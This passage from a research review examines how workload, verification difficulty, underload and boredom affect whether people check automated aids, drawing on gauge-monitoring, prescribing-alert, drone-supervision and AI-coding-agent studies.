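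In the second experiment, 50 people moved a ship around a screen to find out which of several other ships was following them. They could turn on an aid that highlighted suspects, and did so in 52% of trials with five other ships and 63% of trials with 20. This is weak evidence that difficulty affected use of the aid, because use did not differ significantly across all four levels of difficulty, and Patton then compared only the easiest and hardest.

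A third experiment with 86 people used the same task with a wider range of ship numbers. Participants turned the aid on 45% of the time with two ships, 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. Their self-confidence fell sharply between two and 15 ships but hardly fell further with 28. The number of ships still predicted use of the aid after Patton took self-confidence into account, so lower confidence probably didn't fully explain the increase.

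The ship experiments made the task that the aid helped with harder, while the truck experiment made the other task harder. People may therefore use an aid when the task it helps with gets difficult, but fail to see that it could also free them to do something else. If so, they are likely to leave a useful aid off when they are multitasking. Patton's experiments don't establish this, because the tasks and the range of difficulty also differed.

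The earlier findings that workload doesn't affect automation use are not very strong. According to Patton, Riley varied many things at once, and another experiment that found no effect had just ten participants. Ranes and colleagues also found no effect among 17 military aviators, but they compared two orders of difficulty, 3-9-6-9-3 and 9-3-9-6-9. If each stage lasted equally long, the average difficulty was 6 in one and 7.2 in the other, a small difference from which to detect an effect.

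The same aviators did respond to the workload they felt. When their performance dropped, the program offered to take over a task, and they were more likely to accept if they had rated their workload higher. Their ratings averaged about 21 when they accepted and 16 when they did not. Kirlik's argument may explain why workload mattered here, since accepting an offer takes less thought than remembering that help is available. Aviators who used more automation scored better on the tasks but rated their workload about the same.

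### Accepting an aid's advice

An automated aid's advice can be a warning or an all-clear, and workload may change how people treat one but not the other. McBride, Rogers and Fisk tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Workload on Automation Use for Younger and Older Adults* (2011). People did two tasks at once, at three levels of workload, with an aid that was 70% reliable. Both age groups agreed with its all-clears more often than with its warnings. Under high workload, younger adults agreed with more of the warnings, including false ones, and performed worse. Older adults also performed worse, but workload did not change how often they agreed with the aid. Their rate of agreement was already fairly high, which left less room for an increase.

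The younger adults behaved like the woman in the example, but their aid was worse than hers. Accepting more warnings from a 70% reliable aid makes sense only if a person's own judgement has become less accurate than those warnings.

The type of competing task may also matter. According to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resources. Seeing and hearing use different resources, for example, as do processing words and processing spatial information. A driver can listen to directions more easily than she can read them, because her eyes are in use. On the task battery, the theory would predict that the fuel display interferes with monitoring the gauges more than the radio does.

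Phillips and Madhavan, in *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, applied the theory to luggage screening. Eighty-one students looked for knives in X-ray images, with text advice from an aid that was 70% accurate. In one of two blocks they also had to count something, which depended on their group:

| What they counted | Agreed with "knife" warnings: alone → with counting | Agreed with all-clears: alone → with counting |
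|---|---|---|
| A word in a song | 74% → 70% | 70% → 67% |
| A sound in a song | 65% → 72% | 70% → 70% |
| A word in a text | 58% → 65% | 66% → 68% |
| A symbol in a text | 66% → 68% | 69% → 69% |

Three groups agreed with more warnings when distracted, while the group listening for a word agreed with fewer. Phillips and Madhavan suggest that this task disrupted the students' complacency as well as their screening. But the theory doesn't obviously explain why a heard word would have this effect when a written word, which competes more directly with the aid's written advice, had the opposite one. The pattern may also be due to chance, since the differences between groups just missed the usual threshold for significance, for both warnings and all-clears, and each group had only about 20 people.

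All four groups, distracted or not, probably trusted the warnings too much. Only 20% of the bags contained a knife. If the aid was equally accurate for bags with and without one, it gave 28 true warnings and 48 false ones in a block of 200 bags. Only 37% of its warnings would have been right, compared with about 90% of its all-clears. Yet students agreed with warnings and all-clears about equally often. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, and a busy person has little time to work it out.

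### Aids that explain themselves

Designers can try to make an aid's advice easier to judge by showing how the aid reached it, which is called transparency. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. When it also showed how fog, terrain and similar factors would affect each vehicle, students were better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, decided faster and reported a lower workload.

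This benefit may depend on having time to read the explanation. In *Do Concurrent Task Demands Impact the Benefit of Automation Transparency?* (2023), Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft gave some people a second task with no automated help. A more transparent aid improved accuracy for people without the second task, but it made those with the second task faster, more trusting and more inclined to agree with the aid. Busy people seem to have accepted the advice without examining it because it came with an explanation. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft found that transparency also made people more likely to agree with the aid when they had to hurry.

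An aid can instead display a confidence level with each recommendation. Tatasciore and colleagues also tested this by labelling each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident for half of the students. These students rejected more of the "somewhat" confident recommendations, including correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not improve.

### Workload and recovery from a failure

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, asked whether workload predicts how well people step in when automation fails. They had 204 students direct simulated air traffic for three half-hour periods. A computer resolved conflicts between aircraft for half of the students and only highlighted pairs that might conflict for the rest. In both groups, it missed six of the 30 conflicts. The students rated their workload from 1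 to 10 every three minutes, and the missed conflicts came about three minutes after a rating.

For each point that a student's workload rose above her own average, her odds of resolving a conflict that the automation had missed fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who would normally resolve 70% of these conflicts would resolve about 57% after a one-point rise. Students whose workload was higher than other students' did not do clearly worse. A change in one person's workload rating therefore seems more informative than a comparison between two people, who may use the scale differently.

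The result fits the idea that busy people rely on automation but does not prove it. The main experiment had no group that worked entirely by hand, so busy students might have missed just as many conflicts without automation. Traffic that made a student feel busy could also have made the next conflict harder to spot.

Students were also 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their trust rose above their own average. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may reflect a better sense of when the automation will fail. An earlier study by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down and that workload had no effect, so neither result is secure yet.

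### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon fitted a line to results from many experiments and estimated that aids stop helping below about 70% reliability. The estimate has a margin of five points either way, which puts the 75% reliable aid in the vehicle experiment at its upper edge. It is also an average across studies, so the break-even point for a particular job could differ from 70% by much more than five points.

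In the ship example, the break-even point is the accuracy of the person's own answers. An aid she followed blindly would have to be more than 70% reliable to help her when she was busy, and more than 95% reliable when she was not. The 70% matches Wickens and Dixon's figure only by coincidence, but the break-even point generally depends on workload, because the worse people do on their own, the less reliable an aid has to be to help them.

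An unreliable aid is also more dangerous when workload is high. People with time to spare can check its advice or ignore it, and lose little. Wickens and Dixon found that performance depended more on the aid's reliability when workload was high, which suggests that busy people followed the aid more closely, whether it was reliable or not.

Wickens and Dixon's 70% figure is an estimate of the point at which an aid starts to improve performance. Researchers sometimes treat it as a threshold for whether people will rely on an aid, as Tatasciore and colleagues do in explaining why they chose 75%. But people can rely heavily on an aid that makes them worse, or leave a helpful one off. In Patton's second experiment, the aid highlighted the hostile ship in only 62% of trials with 20 ships, but the task was so hard that there was no clear sign the aid helped less in those trials than in trials with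 fewer ships. Some participants never turned it on, even though they were right less than 20% of the time without it.

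## Failures to check automation without multitasking

The best-known summary of the early experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) describe a similar belief about automation bias as the prevailing view in human factors research. They compared that view with published evidence from engineering, psychology and medicine. Of the 890 papers they found, 40 met their criteria, including six in health care. Each study had to report errors by people who were using automation but could have checked it and done the task by hand.

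People with only one task have shown automation bias. Usually the task was to diagnose something rather than monitor it, and checking the machine's answer was complicated.

The review gives reasons to doubt the prevailing view but does less to establish an alternative. Few of the studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with automation than without it. People also get hard diagnoses wrong unaided, so automation may not have caused all the errors. The single tasks that produced bias also tended to be diagnostic and hard to check, so it is difficult to tell which property mattered.

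### What it takes to check a machine

Verification complexity is how much information a person has to find, remember and combine to tell whether the automation is right. It is low on the task battery, where the operator looks at one pointer to see whether it has strayed from the middle of its scale.

Suppose a doctor uses a computer program that diagnoses her patient with pneumonia. To check the diagnosis, she has to read the history and test results and consider other illnesses that would produce the same signs. That is most of the work she would have done without the program. If she checked every diagnosis this thoroughly, the program would save her little work, so she has a reason to skip the check even when she isn't busy.

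The displays that Bailey and Scerbo's participants monitored while flying by hand also differed in verification complexity. The easier displays were gauges with the danger zones marked. The harder ones showed raw numbers that participants had to compare with memorised limits for four kinds of reading, and participants monitored these less well.

### Prescribing with unreliable alerts

Hospital doctors often order medicines on a computer that warns them about dangerous doses and combinations. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated version and gave it to 120 medical students in their last two years of study. Each student worked through nine patient cases. Every case listed medicines to prescribe, including one that would have harmed the patient and that the student was supposed to leave out.

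Three cases had no alerts. In another three, an alert correctly identified the harmful medicine. In the remaining three, the system did not flag the harmful medicine and falsely flagged a safe one.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the harmful medicine (omission error) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe medicine (commission error) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

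Incorrect alerts raised omission errors by about 29 percentage points and commission errors by about 57. The system was wrong in half the cases when it was switched on, which is far worse than a hospital would accept. If it had been right in 90% of cases and the students had behaved the same way, they would have prescribed about 15% of the harmful medicines, compared with 49% without alerts. They would also have left out about 11% of the safe ones instead of 7%.

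The experiment fits the definition of complacency better than many of the gauge studies do, because the experimenters set an explicit standard for checking. They told students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them in the system's built-in drug reference. The students had no deadline and no second task.

The omission errors are harder to interpret because the missed danger and the false alert always came in the same case. A student who had just removed a safe medicine on the system's advice may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking. Some of the 29-point rise could therefore be due to the false alert, and would not occur with a system that gave no alert.

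### Interruptions and harder cases

Lyell and colleagues also tested whether extra demands increased errors. In some cases, the program interrupted students while they were looking up a drug and made them calculate a dose before continuing. When the alerts were incorrect, students made omission errors in 79% of cases whether or not they were interrupted.

This is weak evidence against the multitasking account. An interruption stops the main task, whereas steering an aircraft competes with the gauges for attention the whole time. When students returned to the prescription, they could also see from the half-finished order on the screen where they had stopped.

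Automation bias did not clearly differ between simple and complex cases either. Simple cases had three medicines and three other facts, such as an allergy or a test result, while complex ones had eight medicines and nine other facts. If any medicine could clash with any other item, students had to rule out 12 possible clashes in a simple case and 100 in a complex one. Yet without alerts, they missed the harmful medicine in 46% of simple cases and 48% of complex ones.

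Hardly any of the students can have worked through 100 combinations. They may have looked for a few familiar dangers in both the simpler and the more complex cases, which would explain why adding facts changed so little. Lyell and colleagues concluded that their two levels of complexity may not have differed enough to show an effect.

### What the students checked

The program recorded which pages of the drug reference each student opened. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) used these records to examine how alerts affected checking in the uninterrupted cases. Students opened the page on the harmful medicine in 47% of cases without alerts, but in only 15% of cases with incorrect alerts.

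Students opened a medicine's reference page 44% of the time when an alert correctly named it as harmful and 49% of the time when an alert named it wrongly. So they still used the reference, but the alerts mostly stopped them from looking up medicines that the system had not mentioned, including the harmful ones it missed.

Skipping the reference cannot account for all the extra omission errors. Without alerts, students did not open the relevant page in 127 of 240 cases and missed the danger in 73 of those. With incorrect alerts, they did not open it in 203 cases and missed the danger in 168 of those. Unopened pages rose by 76, but misses among them rose by 95, so at least some students seem to have missed dangers they would have recognised from memory if the system had been off. They had apparently stopped both looking up the unflagged medicines and thinking about them.

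Among students who opened the reference page on the harmful medicine, 46% still prescribed it when they received incorrect alerts, as did 35% when they received no alerts. Students who avoided errors spent a larger share of their time reading the reference, which suggests that some of the others only skimmed it. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of hiring with AI recommendations, also found that how intensively people verified the advice affected the quality of their decisions.

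Lyell and colleagues summarise a separate analysis of the same experiment, which found that students who made omission errors had experienced lower cognitive load than those who did not. Cognitive load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who did not. The omission result fits poorly with Lyell and Coiera's earlier proposal that automation bias goes with high cognitive load, and with their suggestion of reducing the load as a remedy.

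The two claims are compatible if "load" means something different in each. A case that is hard to check places a high task load on every student, but only the students who check it put in the effort. The others let the system decide, and their low workload would then be a result of not checking. Designers therefore can't assume that an aid is safe just because its users report that their work has become easier.

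### One programmer and one coding agent

Software that writes code poses a similar problem, since a program can run without trouble and still do the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Each person worked with one agent on one task at a time.

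The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two tasks its code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made a set of automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers warned in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks in which they missed one. They readily noticed visible defects, but these were hard to miss because a comment explained the problem and participants could not submit their work until the checks passed.

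In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have revealed this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total was not zero.

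Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers' checks stayed generic in 23 tasks, for example when someone asked the agent to check its own code. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they did not see what it meant. These failures differ from forgetting to look at a gauge, because the programmers had to work out what might be wrong before they could test for it, whereas someone monitoring a gauge knows exactly where a fault will appear.

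Participants had to work out much more in some tasks than in others, and they fixed the defect in 75% of attempts at the refund task but only 8% of attempts at the hardest one. They also spent longer on tasks in which they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

After three tasks, the researchers showed people how well their solutions had performed. People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

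A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This resembles the short-lived alertness that the 1993 results suggested, but the 1 of 11 figure comes from just six people.

The study had no group that reviewed the same code without believing an agent had written it, or that wrote the code unaided. A careful programmer would have missed some of the defects anyway, so the 61% that participants failed to fix is not a measure of automation bias. Their high confidence is better evidence of it, because people who find a task too hard usually have some idea that they are struggling, and most participants did not.

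### Missing advice and wrong advice

In the gauge experiments, the automation failed by doing nothing. A decision aid can also fail by giving a wrong answer. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of failure. Three groups of people diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. One group never had an aid. The other two had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then failed without warning. For one of these groups the advice disappeared, and for the other it was wrong.

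While the aid worked, it made people faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. When the advice disappeared, people took longer and became somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues attributed to complacency. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, which the researchers attributed to automation bias.

A person whose advice has disappeared can tell that she has to do the diagnosis herself, whereas a person given wrong advice has an answer and no sign that it needs checking. The silent gauge monitor on the battery falls between these cases because its silence during a failure looks the same as when all is well.

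The prescribing results fit this pattern when compared with performance without alerts. Omission errors were more common than commission errors, at 78% against 64%, but students had missed half of the harmful medicines when working without alerts. False alerts changed their decisions about twice as much as the system's failures to alert them did.

### How far the findings conflict

The claim that people fail to check automation only when they are multitasking is too strong. The narrower claim, that people with nothing else to do catch nearly every failure of an automated gauge monitor, still stands, and none of these studies tested it. The studies used harder checks, often a different kind of error, and a different measure. A gauge fault disappears after ten seconds, so the detection rate depends on looking at the right moment. The medical students could have looked up a drug at any time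 before they finished the case, so bad timing does not explain their failures to check.

Both sets of results may depend on how long a check takes relative to how much attention a catch is worth. In the earlier model, an operator who looks at the gauges at random moments should catch 75% of faults when the automation misses two faults in ten minutes, a look takes half a second and a catch is worth a minute of her attention. The figure drops to 50% if each look takes a full second, or if she is so busy that a catch is worth only 30 seconds of her attention. A hard check and a heavy task load have the same effect in the model because both increase the time a look takes relative to the value of a catch.

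On this view, competing tasks can make a check seem not worth doing, but so can tedium, lack of knowledge and a wish to be finished. The model only covers whether people check. It doesn't explain why some students opened the right page and still prescribed the harmful drug, or why some programmers misread their own test results.

Task load may also do harm that is largely unrelated to the effort each check takes. Strickland and colleagues gave their participants only one task, but they still regard divided attention as an underlying cause of errors with automation in many workplaces. They suggest that busy people may stop tracking how reliable a machine is and rely on their earlier opinion of it.

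It is also debatable whether the prescribing students had just one task, since they had to type in the orders as well as look for dangers. But if those count as two tasks, almost any job would count as multitasking, and the multitasking account would no longer predict when people will fail to check.

A better test would give people either an easy check or a hard one, with or without a second task, and include groups who did the same work unaided. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft's experiment on transparency came fairly close, because explanations should make an aid easier to check. The explanations improved accuracy only for people without a second task.

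## When there is too little to do

Underload is a level of demand so low that a person's attention or readiness to act suffers. The 1993 participants who only watched the gauges caught nearly every fault, but their computer missed one every few minutes, and these frequent misses may have kept them interested. A military drone operator can spend a 12-hour shift watching a house and waiting for someone to come out. If long quiet spells also make people miss things, reducing the other work of someone monitoring an automated system will help only up to a point.

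### The inverted U

Many writers describe the relationship between workload and monitoring performance as an upside-down U. Monitoring is poor when there is very little to do, best at a moderate workload, and poor again when there is too much. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of research on sustained attention, describes such accounts, in which too little demand causes "passive fatigue" and too much causes "active fatigue". *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* cites a study in which performance on the task battery followed the same curve.

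People usually trace the idea to an experiment that Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908. Mice had to learn which of two boxes to enter, and got an electric shock when they chose wrongly. They learned fastest with medium-strength shocks when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but stronger shocks kept speeding up learning when the difference was easy to see. According to EBSCO's reference article on the Yerkes-Dodson law, the psychologist Donald Hebb formally replaced motivation with arousal in 1955. Later writers put stress or mental load on the same axis. Teigen (2017), in *En artikkel for alle arstider*, recalls writing a critical history of the law because he had become annoyed by textbooks that presented it as a finding about arousal and performance.

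Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, call the 1908 work only tangentially related to human performance under stress. The Learning Scientists' *Yerkes-Dodson*, a short critique for teachers, adds that far more human studies find that performance simply falls as stress rises. The inverted-U curve may still hold for monitoring, but the evidence for it has to come from studies of monitoring.

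That evidence is hard to get, because almost any result fits a curve whose peak can be anywhere. If people do better under high load than low load, they were on the left side of the peak, and if they do worse, they were on the right. An experiment with two levels of load therefore can't count against the claim. With three levels, a result contradicts it only if people do worst at the middle level. If load had no effect and chance alone decided how the levels ranked, the results would still fit an inverted U in four of the six possible rankings. With five levels they would fit in 16 of 120, or about 13%, but few experiments have five levels.

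The usual statistical method, fitting a quadratic curve, can also produce a peak that isn't in the data. Suppose people detect 50, 70, 80, 80 and 80% of failures at five rising levels of load. The best-fitting curve peaks near the fourth level and drops by nearly four points at the fifth, although detection never fell. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, argues that an inverted U reported in a recent study of AI use and creativity was spurious. For a fair test, a researcher would name the best level of load in advance and then check whether people did worse on both sides of it.

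Hancock and Ganey prefer an "extended U", in which people adapt to demand, so performance stays roughly level over a wide range and falls only towards the extremes. Unlike an inverted U, it predicts that moderate changes in load should make little difference.

### Does attention shrink when demand is low?

The curve does not explain why low demand would harm performance. If a person has a fixed amount of attention, an easier job should leave more to spare. Young and Stanton, in *Malleable attentional resources theory* (2002), proposed that attentional capacity shrinks to fit the work. A driver whose car steers and controls its own speed would then have less attention available than one who drives by hand. If the automation failed, she would have to handle an ordinary driving problem with reduced capacity. On this theory, underload can harm performance at least as much as overload, as Young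 and Stanton argue in their earlier review.

Young and Stanton tested the theory in a driving simulator with different amounts of automation. Whenever the driving left them time, drivers did a second task, judging whether pairs of rotated figures on the screen matched. The number of correct answers measured how much attention the driving left over. To estimate capacity, Young and Stanton divided that number by the time drivers had spent looking at the figures, which they measured from recordings of the drivers' eyes.

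Young and Stanton found that as automation reduced drivers' workload, their rate of correct answers fell. Suppose a driver gives 30 correct answers in 60 seconds of looking when she drives by hand, and 80 in 200 seconds when the car does most of the driving. She gets more answers right with automation because she has more time, but her rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4 a second. In a later experiment with four levels of driving skill, workload and the rate of correct answers were correlated at almost every level.

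The fall in the rate is evidence that capacity shrank, but drivers may have slowed down for another reason. A driver with 200 seconds to spare has no reason to hurry over each pair of figures. Paying drivers for every correct answer could test this. If their rate immediately returned to what it was in manual driving, they had the capacity all along. Another problem with the method is that the figures themselves add demand. A driver who fills her spare time with them is no longer badly underloaded, so according to the theory her capacity should have grown back.

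A more direct test is to make the automation fail. *I thought you were driving!*, a chapter in Young and Stanton's book on driving automation, does this with learners and experienced drivers. The theory predicts a slow response, but a driver could also be slow because she was looking elsewhere or was surprised. The strongest evidence for the theory would be a driver who had her eyes on the road, expected a failure at some point, and was still slower than she would have been driving manually.

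### Watching as hard work

Young and Stanton's theory assumes that a person monitoring a system has a low workload when few events need attention. Research on vigilance, the ability to stay attentive for long periods, gives reason to doubt this. In a typical vigilance task, a person watches a stream of similar signals for half an hour or more and responds to the rare one that differs. People usually detect fewer of the rare signals as time passes, a drop called the vigilance decrement.

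Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), reviewed behavioural measures, brain measures and people's own ratings. They concluded that the decrement comes from hard mental work, not from understimulation in an easy task, as psychologists had long thought. People finish these tasks less engaged and more distressed, especially when the tasks are harder. Grier and colleagues (2003) point to a 1994 experiment in which absent-minded people did as well as others on a vigilance task but rated it as more mentally demanding. The absent-minded participants seem to have kept up by trying harder, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that monitors become mindless.

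A person might also rate a dull task as demanding because it is unpleasant to sit through, so ratings alone would not settle whether it is demanding, though the brain measures help. A vigilance task also differs from many quiet jobs because its rare targets arrive among many ordinary signals, and the person has to judge every one. The gauges on the battery are similar, because all four pointers keep moving and each look requires a judgement even when nothing is wrong. A drone operator waiting for a chime has far less to judge. A task with few events can therefore require a monitor to work hard or to do almost nothing.

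Helton and Russell (2015) contrast underload accounts of the vigilance decrement, in which the cause is boredom, with resource accounts, in which the cause is the depletion of particular mental resources. If boredom is the cause, a monitor needs more to do, but if depletion is the cause, more work will make the decrement worse, and she needs a rest or a display that is easier to read.

### Wandering minds

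A bored operator may keep watching the screen while thinking about something else. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an experiment in which Casner and Schooler asked pilots what they were thinking about at set times during a simulated approach to landing. Pilots who had more automation and no manual tasks were more likely to be thinking about unrelated matters. Designers usually hope that pilots will use this free time to plan ahead.

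Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, asked whether this happens because people trust reliable automation. Sixteen employees of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong side 40% of the time on one day and 7% on another. About every two minutes, a question about where their attention had been appeared on a second screen.

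Thoughts unrelated to the task made up 30% of reports in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten. In those last ten minutes, another third of reports related to the task only indirectly, such as worries about one's own performance, so people were concentrating on the drone at only about one probe in five. The autopilot's reliability made no significant difference to how often people had unrelated thoughts, although they trusted the worse autopilot less and found it more demanding. With 16 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. But people's minds wandered even when the autopilot got two decisions in five wrong, which suggests that too much trust is not the only cause of mind wandering.

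Regular activity did not prevent mind wandering either. Participants had to click a button at the start and end of each manoeuvre, about once every 22 seconds on average. When their minds had wandered, they rated the task as less demanding and their pupils were smaller. This could mean that mind wandering makes people put in less effort, or that minds wander when the task happens to be easy.

In most studies, boredom from a lack of events is hard to separate from tiredness, since both build up during a long session. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the two. Twelve volunteers watched an autopilot change a simulated aircraft's altitude, speed, heading or flaps, and judged whether each change went in the same direction as the last. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds, regardless of how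 long the session had lasted. The researchers assumed that long waits would cause disengagement and that the 90-minute session would reduce vigilance.

| Eye measure | After a longer wait | Later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps between places | Fewer | No clear change |
| Length of each stop | Longer | Shorter |
| Number of blinks | Slightly fewer | More |
| Length of blinks | No clear change | Longer |
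| Eyelid opening | No clear change | Narrower, but uncertain |

The patterns look different, which is useful for building a detector, but the effects on performance were small. The researchers estimated that people responded about a quarter of a second later after the longest wait than after the shortest. Accuracy stayed near 90%. Responses got no slower over the session, even though people's eyes were tired. Eye movements just before a change correctly predicted whether a response would be fast or slow at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

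The analysis left out changes that people did not respond to at all, which made up about a tenth of the total and matter most for complacency. The researchers also did not ask people what they were thinking, so the link between long waits and disengagement remains an assumption.

### Bored operators of unmanned vehicles

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, studied a job with much less to do. Their participants supervised several simulated drones for four hours, and the system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They could check their phones, read or get up for a snack. On average, they spent almost half of the time distracted.

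The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it, and four of the top five were distracted for more than a third. These figures don't quite agree, because the runner-up must have been one of the four. Another paper from the same laboratory reports that he was distracted for about 45% of the session, which fits better. The runner-up switched his attention back and forth regularly, giving the drones just enough when they needed it.

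His success fits Moray's argument about sensible monitoring. A drone that has found a target can wait a little, unlike a gauge fault on the battery, though the delay loses some points. A person who looks up every few minutes will lose few points, even if he reads a novel between looks.

In the experiment covered by MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, operators who stayed more vigilant generally performed better, though some distracted operators also did well. The article reported that a little distraction improved performance, but the experiment can't show this because it didn't assign people to be distracted or attentive. There is stronger evidence that people looked for work. The system needed them 5% of the time, but they spent 11% of the time interacting with it.

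Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (2012), tried to teach the runner-up's habit to others. Nine students each did two four-hour sessions, and in one of them, chimes came in waves to prompt the students to look at the screen. The chimes did not significantly change their scores or attention, and some students found the chimes confusing when they were already working.

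These students were distracted only 12% of the time, so the chimes had little distraction to reduce. The required tasks would have taken about five minutes of the four hours, but the students spent about 35 minutes working with the system. Mkrtchyan and colleagues thought the chimes might suit easily distracted people, because the most distracted student scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them. This is weak evidence, since his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first.

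### Can a second task help?

Cummings told MIT News that occasional busywork might keep an operator engaged. It would help only if it restored more attention than it took. Suppose an operator's mind wanders 40% of the time, leaving her available to notice a failure for the other 60%. A small extra task that halves the wandering would raise her availability to 80%, except that she can't watch the gauges while she does it. If the task takes up a tenth of her time, her availability is about 72%. If it takes up a quarter, her availability is 60%, the same as without the task. A task that leaves the eyes free should interfere less with monitoring than one that doesn't, such as reading a phone in an automated car.

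Experiments support both possibilities. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites one in which performance fell markedly over time under low and high cognitive load but held steady under an intermediate load. The paper adds that researchers have not always replicated this result. Kennedy's simulated landing, described earlier, gives some further support for an intermediate load, since people with partial automation were the least likely to miss the truck on the runway. But partial automation changes the flying itself, so the experiment does not quite test the effect of adding a task.

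In the battery experiments described earlier, by contrast, people generally caught more problems when the gauges were their only task. But the competing tasks were demanding, and people who already catch nearly everything have little room to improve. The most helpful experiment would start with people who are monitoring badly because they are bored, then give them a small extra task. Occasionally giving them control of the machine might also help.

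### When the load changes

Underloaded operators may struggle most when a quiet period ends. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes armoured vehicle crews who spend long periods watching for the rare event that requires them to act, a task people are poorly suited to, particularly when they have lost sleep.

If capacity shrinks in quiet periods, a sudden rise in demand should be harder to handle than a gradual one, which gives capacity time to grow. *Effects of Workload and Workload Transitions on Attention Allocation* (Moacdieh, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two with 21 students in a drone simulation where the load stayed low, stayed high, or rose from low to high either suddenly or gradually. The researchers expected the sudden rise to do more harm, but they found no significant overall difference in performance or in where people looked. Compared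 with a steady load, both kinds of rise changed how people handled their main and secondary tasks.

This result is only weak evidence against the theory, because Young and Stanton's basic claim leaves open how quickly capacity recovers. If recovery takes ten seconds, a score averaged over several minutes would barely change, though ten seconds is a long time for a driver whose automation has just failed. The students also had not spent hours being bored beforehand. *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task* (2015) comes closer to real work. It used brain imaging to study people who moved to a high workload after a long, dull period, but the study was designed to detect unusual states of attention.

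An earlier workload can also affect people after it has ended, which researchers call hysteresis. After a busy spell, someone may still feel overloaded even though the work has become easy. Most of the theories that Moacdieh and colleagues reviewed try to explain why a drop in load tends to do more harm than a rise. *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking* (Kim, House and colleagues, 2019) cites a study that seems to show the reverse, in which performance improved after a drop but not after a rise.

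Both can be true, because they may use different comparisons. Suppose an operator catches 70% of faults when busy, 90% when her day has been quiet, and 80% just after a busy spell. The 80% is ten points above her busy rate and ten points below her usual quiet rate, but only the second comparison measures an after-effect.

Kim and colleagues had 20 people do the Air Force version of the battery at low, then high, then low demand, and found after-effects in both performance and brain activity. None of them had used the battery before. By the last stage they were more practiced than in the first and probably more tired, and either difference could have changed their scores even if the high-demand stage had no lingering effect. A comparison group that worked at low demand throughout would show how much of the change came from practice and fatigue.

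## Who misses failures, and what practice and training change

Average detection rates hide large differences between people. In the 1993 multitask experiment, participants whose automation had constant reliability caught a third of its failures overall, but in one ten-minute block as many as half of these participants caught none.

Chance accounts for some of this. The more reliable automation left only two failures in a block, and if everyone had the same 33% chance of catching each one, about 45% of people would miss both. With the less reliable automation, which left seven, about 6% would miss them all. But by chance alone, only about one person in 3,000 would miss all 20 failures over ten blocks. Researchers have looked for traits they can measure beforehand to predict who will do badly.

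### The Complacency Potential Rating Scale

In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate how far they agree with statements about everyday automation, such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." MITRE's *Lessons Lost* (2021) reports that 139 undergraduates completed the original version and that another 175 gave similar results. The items fell into groups that the designers labelled confidence, reliance, trust and safety.

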